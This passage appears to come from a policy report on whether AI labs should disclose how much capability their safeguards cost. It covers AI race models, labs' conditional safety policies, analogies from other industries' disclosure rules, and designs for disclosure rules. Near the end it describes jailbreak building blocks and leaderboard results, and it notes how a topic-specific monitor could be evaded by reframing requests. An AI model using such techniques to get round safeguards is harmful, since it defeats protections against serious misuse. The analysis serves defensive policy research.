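Each lab earns more by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does. So both drop it and lose the benefit of 3, and neither gains any sales. If the published cost were 2, the same reasoning would lead both labs to keep it.

This can happen even if lab B publishes nothing. Lab B may never have measured how much its own safeguard reduces capability, but it can make a rough estimate from lab A's figure. Published figures can also lead labs to add safeguards. A lab that had avoided a classifier because it expected to lose five points might add one after reading that a competitor lost two.

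Publishing the safety gain alongside the cost can change the result again. If buyers value the protection at $1.5 million a month, a safeguard that would have lost the lab $4 million in monthly sales loses it only $2.5 million, so a monthly benefit of $3 million is enough to keep it. This works best when the buyer is the person protected. OpenAI's confirmation policy prevented most unauthorised transactions by its GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and a firm that lets an agent spend its money would put up with many interruptions for that protection.

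Protection against biological weapons is different because it benefits everybody, and hardly any of that benefit goes to the company buying a writing assistant. Buyers might value it at close to nothing, and the lab would be back to losing nearly $4 million. Publishing a safety gain can also show that a safeguard is weak. The confirmation policy made much less difference with OpenAI's newer Astra model, and some customers would reasonably ask to switch the policy off.

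### Races in which knowing more is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known formal argument that information can make AI development more dangerous. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

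A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams face the same choice. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives the safety level in the first row below.

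| What each team knows | Safety of the winner (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* |

In the last row, *Δ* is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level at least *Δ* lower. That would give it *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to *Δ*/*e*, the point at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

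Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2, and actual capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75. If each knows both, the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.2, matching the gap between them, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 80%. But if the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, knowing both leads the stronger team to raise its safety from 0.9 to 1, because the weaker team is too far behind to be a threat.

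Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is never most dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but AI companies can't return to that state. When teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own, the two races between bitter rivals become more dangerous and the one with less enmity becomes safer. With five teams, the extra knowledge makes hardly any difference because the race is already so dangerous.

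These results are only indirect evidence about publishing capability costs. Every team in the model already knows that each unit of safety lowers its score by exactly one unit, so the model can't predict what happens when that cost is secret. However, a lab's published costs could reveal how capable its underlying AI model is. If the lab's released model scores 76 and its safeguards lower the score by four points, rivals learn that it could sell a model that scores 80. A competitor at 78 that thought it was ahead would learn that it was behind.

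Labs already advertise the scores of their released models, so publishing the capability cost of each safety intervention would add only a little to what rivals know. Information about unreleased models would probably affect the race much more, and a disclosure rule for released products wouldn't reveal it.

### How much luck and market structure matter

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny advantage worth cutting safety for. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning against a rival is:

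*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 50.

The effect of information depends on this number. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, and safer when it was below. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more than it does at that point, a state has little to gain from cutting safety even against a close rival, and a state that can see it is hopelessly behind stops taking risks to catch up.

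The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build more missiles, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. Accurate information might have prevented some of that rush. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States sped up, launching its own satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

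The market for AI models looks much less decisive than either race. A company with the second-best coding model can still sell it, perhaps at a lower price, and different customers prefer different products, so the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues supports openness here. The case for secrecy would be stronger if labs believed that the first company to automate AI research would gain a permanent lead, because a few points of capability could then be worth far more than this year's sales.

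Competing sellers also share responsibility for safety. In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but in practice many companies' AI systems are in use at once. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, both states invested less in safety, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions while its rival got some of the benefit. A lab that publishes a high capability cost could make this worse by reminding competitors how much capability they can keep by relying on another lab's precautions.

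Another important assumption is that a disaster harms everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points this out when applying the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption in its race model, in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on those that skip precautions. Actual harms usually fall somewhere between these two assumptions. If a bank's agent leaks customer records, the company that made the model may lose the bank's business and face a lawsuit. An engineered pandemic would hurt that company's competitors as badly as the company itself.

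*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a large shared disaster may not frighten everyone into caution, and describes a race in which the players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. A lab that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway would lose profits by holding back and still face the disaster. For such a lab, a published capability cost is an estimate of what it would give up for no benefit.

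A weaker competitor doesn't always cut corners, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Commercial labs want to outsell one another, but most would presumably prefer a rival's success to a catastrophe. The models' most alarming results assume very hostile competitors, so they are a poor guide to ordinary competition for customers.

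### Cheaper safeguards and greater risk-taking

Even if publishing capability costs helped researchers design safeguards that reduce capability less, AI might not become much safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this problem in a 2022 working paper, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. In their model, a company can get a more capable AI system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but it also lets the company increase capability further.

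For example, suppose a lab's model scores 80 and has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. A better classifier would cut that chance to 5% at the same score. The lab could instead use the new classifier and lift some other restrictions, raising the score to 84 but cutting the chance of an accident only to 9%. Economists call this risk compensation. It happens with seat belts too, but labs, unlike most drivers, compete for customers, which gives them another reason to take more risk.

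A lab has no reason to offset a safer method by taking more risks if those risks wouldn't make its model more capable. A reckless company may already have removed every restriction that was holding its model back. It would then keep the full benefit of the safer method, provided the method reduces capability little enough for the company to adopt it. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may do the most good at careless companies and may encourage more risk-taking at fairly careful ones.

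In the model, risk compensation can cancel out all of a safety gain, but it leaves people worse off only under restrictive assumptions. Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice. Money works similarly to capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers as dividing their spending between safety and performance, so a lab that saves money on a safeguard can spend it on performance.

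Some safety interventions are easier to cut than others. A developer can loosen a classifier's threshold or an access rule in an afternoon, directly trading safety for usefulness. Anthropic did something like this in September, when it made Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards more precise and let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. That may well have been the right decision, since defenders need such searches. A data filter is much harder to remove because the model has to be retrained.

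### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Written safety policies are better evidence than models about how companies expect to respond to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must provide evidence that they are.

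The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), and it still seems to be in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement since.

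If every lab published a list of its safeguards with the capability cost of each, OpenAI could more easily confirm that a competitor lacked one, which could help loosen safeguards. But the cost figures alone wouldn't satisfy the clause, which depends on whether a rival has comparable safeguards, not on how much those safeguards reduce capability. OpenAI would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence of this, which would lead to more disclosure about how well its safeguards work.

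A rival can use a published cost to estimate how much it would save by dropping a safety measure. OpenAI's system card for Astra described the computing cost of its new monitoring only as "significant", but Constantin put the overhead at about 20%. A competitor with a similar system now knows that leaving out such monitoring would save about a sixth of its computing. Nobody has shown that a competitor has done this, though a company that had would be unlikely to disclose the reason.

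Anthropic has moved from promising to pause on its own towards promises that depend partly on what others do. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is fairly direct evidence that a leading lab considers competitive pressure when it decides what to promise.

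The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reasoning in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

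| What Anthropic must have good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with highly capable models can make such a case | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

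Published costs could improve safety through the last commitment. Anthropic needs to know what a safeguard cost a rival to judge whether it could adopt that safeguard at a similar cost. If the rival published results showing strong protection with little lost capability, Anthropic would find it hard to justify keeping a weaker safeguard. "Cost" and "effort" in the policy presumably cover money and staff time as well as capability, so benchmark scores would be only part of the evidence.

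All of these clauses are conditional promises that the companies wrote and can rewrite. They show that both labs expect rivals' behaviour to affect their own, in both directions, but they don't show how either lab would react to a particular published figure.

A more recent decision suggests that a visible sacrifice doesn't always hurt a company. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to work on protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

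The jump in the share price is weak evidence that investors welcome safety costs. A six-week delay doesn't make any product worse. Investors may also have taken it as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, or liked Amodei's wider plans. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, set out principles for AI legislation, and a law that slowed every lab would mean Anthropic didn't have to slow down alone. Still, anyone who thinks investors automatically punish a company for being careful has to explain why they didn't this time.

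### What buyers of open models care about

If buyers were very sensitive to safeguards, they could easily escape them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove many of its refusals with further training. Hugging Face switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, in this way in July.

But many customers choose open models for other reasons. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap. For a customer service agent that handles millions of messages, a large difference in price can easily outweigh a few points on a benchmark. Such an agent also rarely needs to discuss malware or toxins, so a closed model's safeguards would have removed very little capability that Airbnb needed.

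The popularity of cheap open models therefore shows that buyers will switch, but not that a published capability cost would make them do so. In the simple model above, one point of perceived capability cost lost a lab $1 million a month. The real figure is probably much smaller for most ordinary customers, but it could be far larger for security firms and biology laboratories. Publication would put the most pressure on the safeguards that affect those specialists, including many that protect against the most serious misuse.

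Open models also limit what a lab can achieve by keeping its capability costs secret. A security analyst whose questions Fable keeps refusing can put them to an open model and compare the answers. Because the two models differ in other ways, the analyst may well blame safeguards for weaknesses they didn't cause. Publishing a carefully measured figure could then reduce the pressure on the lab to cut safeguards.

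### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

No study has tested what happens when AI labs publish capability costs, but economists have studied other industries in which companies or professionals had to reveal something about their quality. Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous apparent success.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county began requiring display at different times, and some left it voluntary. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences to compare restaurants with and without the requirement. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California.

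Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that customers hadn't merely moved to cleaner ones.

The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using better hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. They found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so illness would probably have fallen afterwards even without the cards. They also found the same apparent benefit when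 they applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

This leaves good evidence that customers reacted to the grades but little evidence that the grades prevented illness. Inspectors can also become more generous when one point separates a B from an A, so rising scores don't prove that kitchens improved. A lab could similarly tune a model to do well on the questions used to measure over-refusal without making it more useful to its users.

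A more basic difference is that hygiene grades measure safety, which diners want for themselves, while a capability cost published alone shows buyers only what they lose to safety. The restaurant equivalent would be a card in the window showing how much cleaning adds to the price of each meal, but not how clean the kitchen is. Customers might respond by choosing the restaurant that cleans least. The Los Angeles results therefore support publishing safety gains more than they support publishing costs alone.

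Surgeons' report cards show how disclosure can do harm even when it reports something patients care about. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but imperfectly. A surgeon who suspected the adjustment was too small could protect a good record by refusing the sickest patients.

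David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the United States. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so deaths after bypass surgery alone would have been misleading. The researchers therefore also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons couldn't select.

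After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to those in other states. Their hospital spending in the year before the operation, a rough measure of illness, fell by around 4–5%. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to their condition. But overall the report cards led to more spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, publication had done more harm than good.

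Other research is more favourable. Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly patients in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and that patients were not leaving the state for surgery in greater numbers. Some of that fall could reflect surgeons choosing healthier patients, a problem Dranove and colleagues designed their study to avoid. But the Dranove data ended in 1994, so that study couldn't show whether the harm lasted once surgeons and patients got used to the system.

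Suppose a lab has to publish how often its classifier blocks legitimate biology questions. It could improve the figure by making the classifier more precise, or by moving biologists into a separate access programme that the published average doesn't cover. It could also weaken the classifier, which would lower the figure immediately and might go unnoticed until somebody misused the model. A rule that required labs to publish only the capability cost would reward all three changes.

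People may also respond to published results for reasons other than sales. In *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), Jonathan Kolstad studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania and found that learning how they compared with their peers affected the quality of their work about four times as much as the financial incentive from changes in demand. Engineers who read that a rival's classifier blocks a tenth as many harmless questions as theirs may want to fix it even if no customer has complained.

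## What a disclosure rule could require

California, New York and the European Union already have rules that make AI developers describe their safeguards and report tests of dangerous abilities. None appears to require developers to report the capability cost of a safeguard, though the EU's rules come close to requiring the tests that would measure it.

### What the existing rules demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was set to take effect on January 1, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

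These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, what protections they apply, and how they use outside reviewers to check them. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a summary of the company's risk assessments and their results.

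"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company therefore has to discuss whether its biology classifier would stop someone making a weapon, but not how often it blocks vaccine researchers. The requirement about restrictions on use comes closest to requiring that figure, but a company could probably meet it by writing that some biology requests go to a weaker model, without saying how many.

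The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. A false claim that a classifier hardly affects legitimate work might escape this ban, because it concerns usefulness and not risk, so a rule on capability costs would need its own ban on false or misleading statements. But AGORA's text encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in these reports, so a few labs that published their capability costs could set a practice that the law already encourages others to match.

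New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with language similar to California's. The amended act does not appear to require labs to disclose capability costs, and neither state requires an outside audit.

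The EU's rules go further. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission gained the power to enforce for these models in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

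Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe every safety measure and its limitations, and explain how test scores differ between versions of the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out as much of the model's ability as they can. The code requires this comparison only for dangerous abilities, so a company doesn't have to test the model with and without safeguards on ordinary chemistry.

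The code's preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But a company can't show that a reduction is not undue unless somebody measures it, and the code sets no test for this.

A more useful provision gives independent evaluators free access to two versions of a model, the most capable one on the market and the one with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Evaluators could give both versions the same biology exam and subtract the scores. But the code grants this access for monitoring serious risks, so a company could reasonably object to an evaluator who used it to measure lost usefulness.

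The rules also differ in what a company may withhold. California lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In the EU, the AI Office gets the full report unless national security law forbids it. The public gets at most a summary, which leaves out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards.

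A rule on capability costs could copy most of this, but the exemption for trade secrets would be a serious loophole. A company could plausibly call the computing cost of its classifier a trade secret, and perhaps every other figure. A better rule would exempt only the figures that would help attackers.

### Four designs and an imaginary lab

A disclosure rule could require labs to report how much capability is lost to each safety intervention, or one total for all of them. It could require a report only when a loss passes some threshold. Alternatively, it could have labs give their figures in confidence to an outside evaluator, who would check them and publish a range.

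Suppose a lab has a model with five interventions:

- a filter on its pretraining data
- two classifiers that often flag the same requests
- a monitor that is easier to evade if attackers know which subjects it covers
- extra training that teaches the model to check its work before taking a risky action, which also improves its ordinary work

The table shows what the public would learn under each design. The numbers are invented and represent points lost on a test of legitimate tasks.

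| Intervention | Figure for each | One total | Only costs above 2 points | Evaluator's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 1 to 4, estimated from small models | Left out | Unclear | 0 to 5 |
| Two classifiers | 1.5 and 1, each measured as the last one added | Part of a total of 5 | Nothing | 3 to 5 for the pair |
| Monitor | 3, all on virology questions | Part of a total of 5 | 3 | 2 to 4, subject withheld |
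| Extra training | −2 | Part of a total of 5 | Nothing | −3 to −1 |

### When the comparison model doesn't exist

The lab trained its large model only on filtered data, so it has no unfiltered version to test. Pretraining one would roughly double the lab's largest computing bill. This is the strongest form of the objection that disclosure is too expensive.

Using small models keeps the extra computing manageable. If the lab trains a filtered and an unfiltered model at each of three sizes, using 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the large model's training computing per run, the six runs together use 2 × (0.1 + 0.3 + 1) = 2.8% as much computing as the large one. Labs often train small models anyway to plan a large one, so the extra computing could be about half that. A rule could accept an estimate made this way as long as the lab labelled it as an estimate.

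The objection is much weaker for the other interventions, because the lab can switch off a classifier or repeat only the later training. Small companies might still struggle, but a disclosure rule could require less of them, as existing rules do. California puts its heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU code lets small companies give less detail.

Requiring a single total would be easier for the lab, but only because the total would leave out any capability lost to data filtering. The lab could then lower its published total by shifting its protections from classifiers to data filtering, even if users lost more capability than before. The rule would therefore have to make the lab list everything the total leaves out.

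A threshold works worst here because a lab that never runs the comparison never finds a capability cost above it, so labs would have a reason not to measure. Lawmakers could fix this by treating an unmeasured cost as above the threshold until the lab showed otherwise, which would give the lab a reason to train the small pairs.

An outside evaluator can't test an unfiltered model that the lab never trained, but could check the lab's small-model experiments and ask virologists to read a sample of the documents the filter removed. If a third of the sample came from vaccine research, the evaluator would have good reason to publish a wide range for the estimated capability loss.

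### Safeguards that overlap or offset each other

In the example, the first classifier alone would lower the score by 3 points and the second by 2.5. They share 1.5 points of failures, so together they lower it by 4. If the lab measures each one as the last safeguard added, the drops are only 1.5 and 1. Both are below the threshold of 2, so the lab reports neither. If the two classifiers were identical, neither would appear to lower the score, because the other would still block the same requests when one was switched off.

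A lab could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting one classifier that exceeds it into several smaller ones that don't. To prevent that, the rule should apply the threshold to the combined capability loss from all safeguards, and require separate figures whenever the total exceeds it. A rule that required a figure for each intervention would also need a joint figure for any that overlap.

A single total handles overlap between interventions well, but it can hide losses when one of the interventions improves capability. The classifiers and the monitor take away 7 points and the extra training gives back 2, so the lab reports a loss of 5. A few more gains of that kind could bring the reported loss to zero, even if the model still refused to discuss a biologist's work with her. Publishing total losses and total gains separately would avoid this.

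A threshold that covers only losses above 2 would leave out the gain, which is recorded as a loss of −2. If every lab reported only its large losses, readers would conclude that safety work always makes models worse, and researchers would miss the methods most worth copying. The threshold should apply to large changes in either direction.

Thresholds can also imply more precision than the measurements have, so whether a lab has to report could depend mostly on luck. Suppose the lab tests the model with and without a safeguard on the same 500 tasks, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the safeguard truly lowers the score by 3 points, the measured drop will fall below a 2-point threshold about a quarter of the time. If it truly lowers the score by 1 point, the measured drop will exceed the threshold just as often.

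A better rule would apply the threshold to the top of the 95% confidence interval. With 500 tasks, the top of the interval would be about 2.8 points even if the lab measured no drop in capability, so the lab would have to report. It could avoid reporting only by testing on more tasks, and about 960 would be enough in this example. Under a simple threshold, a lab isn't penalized for running a small, noisy test and may avoid reporting by chance.

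### Figures that help attackers

If the lab reports that its monitor lowers the model's score by 3 points and that the whole loss falls on virology questions, an attacker learns what the monitor covers and could try describing the same problem as one from another field. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the total loss of 5 points. A rule requiring disclosure only above a threshold would reveal the monitor's effect in this case. If the lab also had to list all its safeguards, an attacker could infer that the ones without published figures rarely intervene.

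An outside evaluator handles this example best because it can see the breakdown by subject and publish only a range. But virologists would then not learn that they are the ones affected. The lab could tell approved researchers directly, much as it might already exempt them from its classifiers.

The evaluator has to be competent and independent enough for readers to trust the range. Under the European Commission's code, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

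The code leaves the choice of evaluators partly to the company. This is a weakness because a lab would naturally prefer an evaluator known for publishing favorable ranges. A regulator could assign evaluators instead, and could require the narrowest range that the evidence supports, since a range as wide as "between 0 and 10 points" would satisfy the rule without being useful. California and New York would need new legislation for any of this, because neither requires outside audits.

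A lab could also combine these designs by publishing one total, adding separate figures for safeguards it can easily switch off, and sending only the sensitive figures to an evaluator. Unlike any single design, this combination would have worked tolerably well on all four hard examples.

### A reporting template

Whichever design lawmakers chose, the figures would be much easier to compare if every lab reported them the same way. Here is an example entry for one safeguard, with invented numbers.

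| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Biology classifier, version 3, in use from March 1; blocks flagged requests with no fallback |
| Baseline | The same model and other safeguards, with this classifier off |
| Tasks | 2,000 legitimate biology tasks, half public and half private |
| Score without | 78.0% |
| Score with | 75.5% |
| Uncertainty | Cost of 2.5 points; 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2 |
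| Over-refusal | 3.2% of these tasks; 0.04% of harmless conversations in ordinary use |
| Added computing | 4% |
| Safety gain | Successful jailbreaks fall from 30% to 3% of 1,000 attempts |

The version and date matter because a lab can retune a classifier in an afternoon. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, and a stricter classifier might not count as a substantial modification. A rule on capability costs should require a new entry whenever a classifier change noticeably affects users.

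The classifier blocked 64 tasks on the test, but the model would have got 14 of those wrong anyway. The capability cost of 2.5 points comes from the other 50, so it is lower than the over-refusal rate. The lab can count those 50 exactly by running the classifier on saved answers, which also makes the confidence interval unusually narrow.

The template gives two over-refusal rates because buyers have different needs. A hospital laboratory would look at the 3.2% rate, while an accountancy firm could ignore the classifier. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends a similar pairing in another field, advising researchers to count both harmful answers and over-refusals as failures.

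An interval of 1.8 to 3.2 can still look more exact than it is, because it allows for chance in which tasks ended up in the test but not for the possibility that the whole set is a poor match for what biologists do. If the tasks are mostly exam questions, the capability cost for somebody planning experiments could be far higher. Labs should therefore publish a sample of the tasks, but they should still publish the interval, because a buyer with no figure has to guess.

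Labs could also tune their safeguards to the test. A lab that knew the 2,000 tasks could train its classifier to allow them while still blocking similar questions from customers. Companies that run independent tests already try to prevent this. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its Decision Index from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming, and the security company Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

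If half the tasks were private, tuning to the public ones would show up as a difference between the halves. Suppose the 2.5-point drop were 1 point on the public tasks and 4 on the private ones. With 1,000 tasks in each half, that gap would be more than four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The evaluator would need to assign tasks to the halves at random, because otherwise the private half might simply be harder.

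Private test questions may not stay private, because testers have to send them to the company's model. The European Commission's code forbids companies from storing or training on outside evaluators' questions without permission. A rule on capability costs would need to include the same protection.

### What outsiders can measure without a company's help

Anybody with access to a model can ask it questions and count refusals, so outsiders can already fill in parts of the template. The most relevant attempt is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on December 1 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests and covered 56 models at launch. Four of the tests come from public evaluations, and the firm built the fifth to see whether refusals hold when users try common tricks to get round them.

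For each kind of harm, the testers send the model harmful and harmless requests. They calculate the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, then average the two, giving more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

A combined score can hide a large difference in over-refusal. Suppose refusals had a weight of 60% in a simple weighted average:

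| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 90.8 |
| Permissive | 90% | 92% | 90.8 |

The cautious model refuses harmless requests two and a half times as often as the other model, but both get the same score, so a buyer needs to see the two rates separately.

Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scoring fairer, because few people will argue about whether the model should have refused. But it leaves out dual-use requests, so a model could score very well on the index and still frustrate a security engineer who asks about malware.

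The index also tests closed and open-weight models in different configurations. Testers reach closed models through the developer's service, with whatever safeguards it applies, but run open-weight models themselves without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to represent an attacker, who would also leave the classifiers out. It is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own classifier and wants to know how often the combination would refuse its staff.

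FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures the safety gain more thoroughly. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how easily attackers could get round the safeguards of four leading models in July. Adam Gleave, one of the contributors, also co-wrote the 2025 proposal that companies report tests from before and after they apply safeguards.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as playing a role, encoding the request or inventing earlier messages in which the model complied. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that experts had put together. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

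| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between the first two models and the others is far too large to be due to chance. The zeros are less conclusive, because even with no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Such attacks are often more powerful, so a determined expert might still get through.

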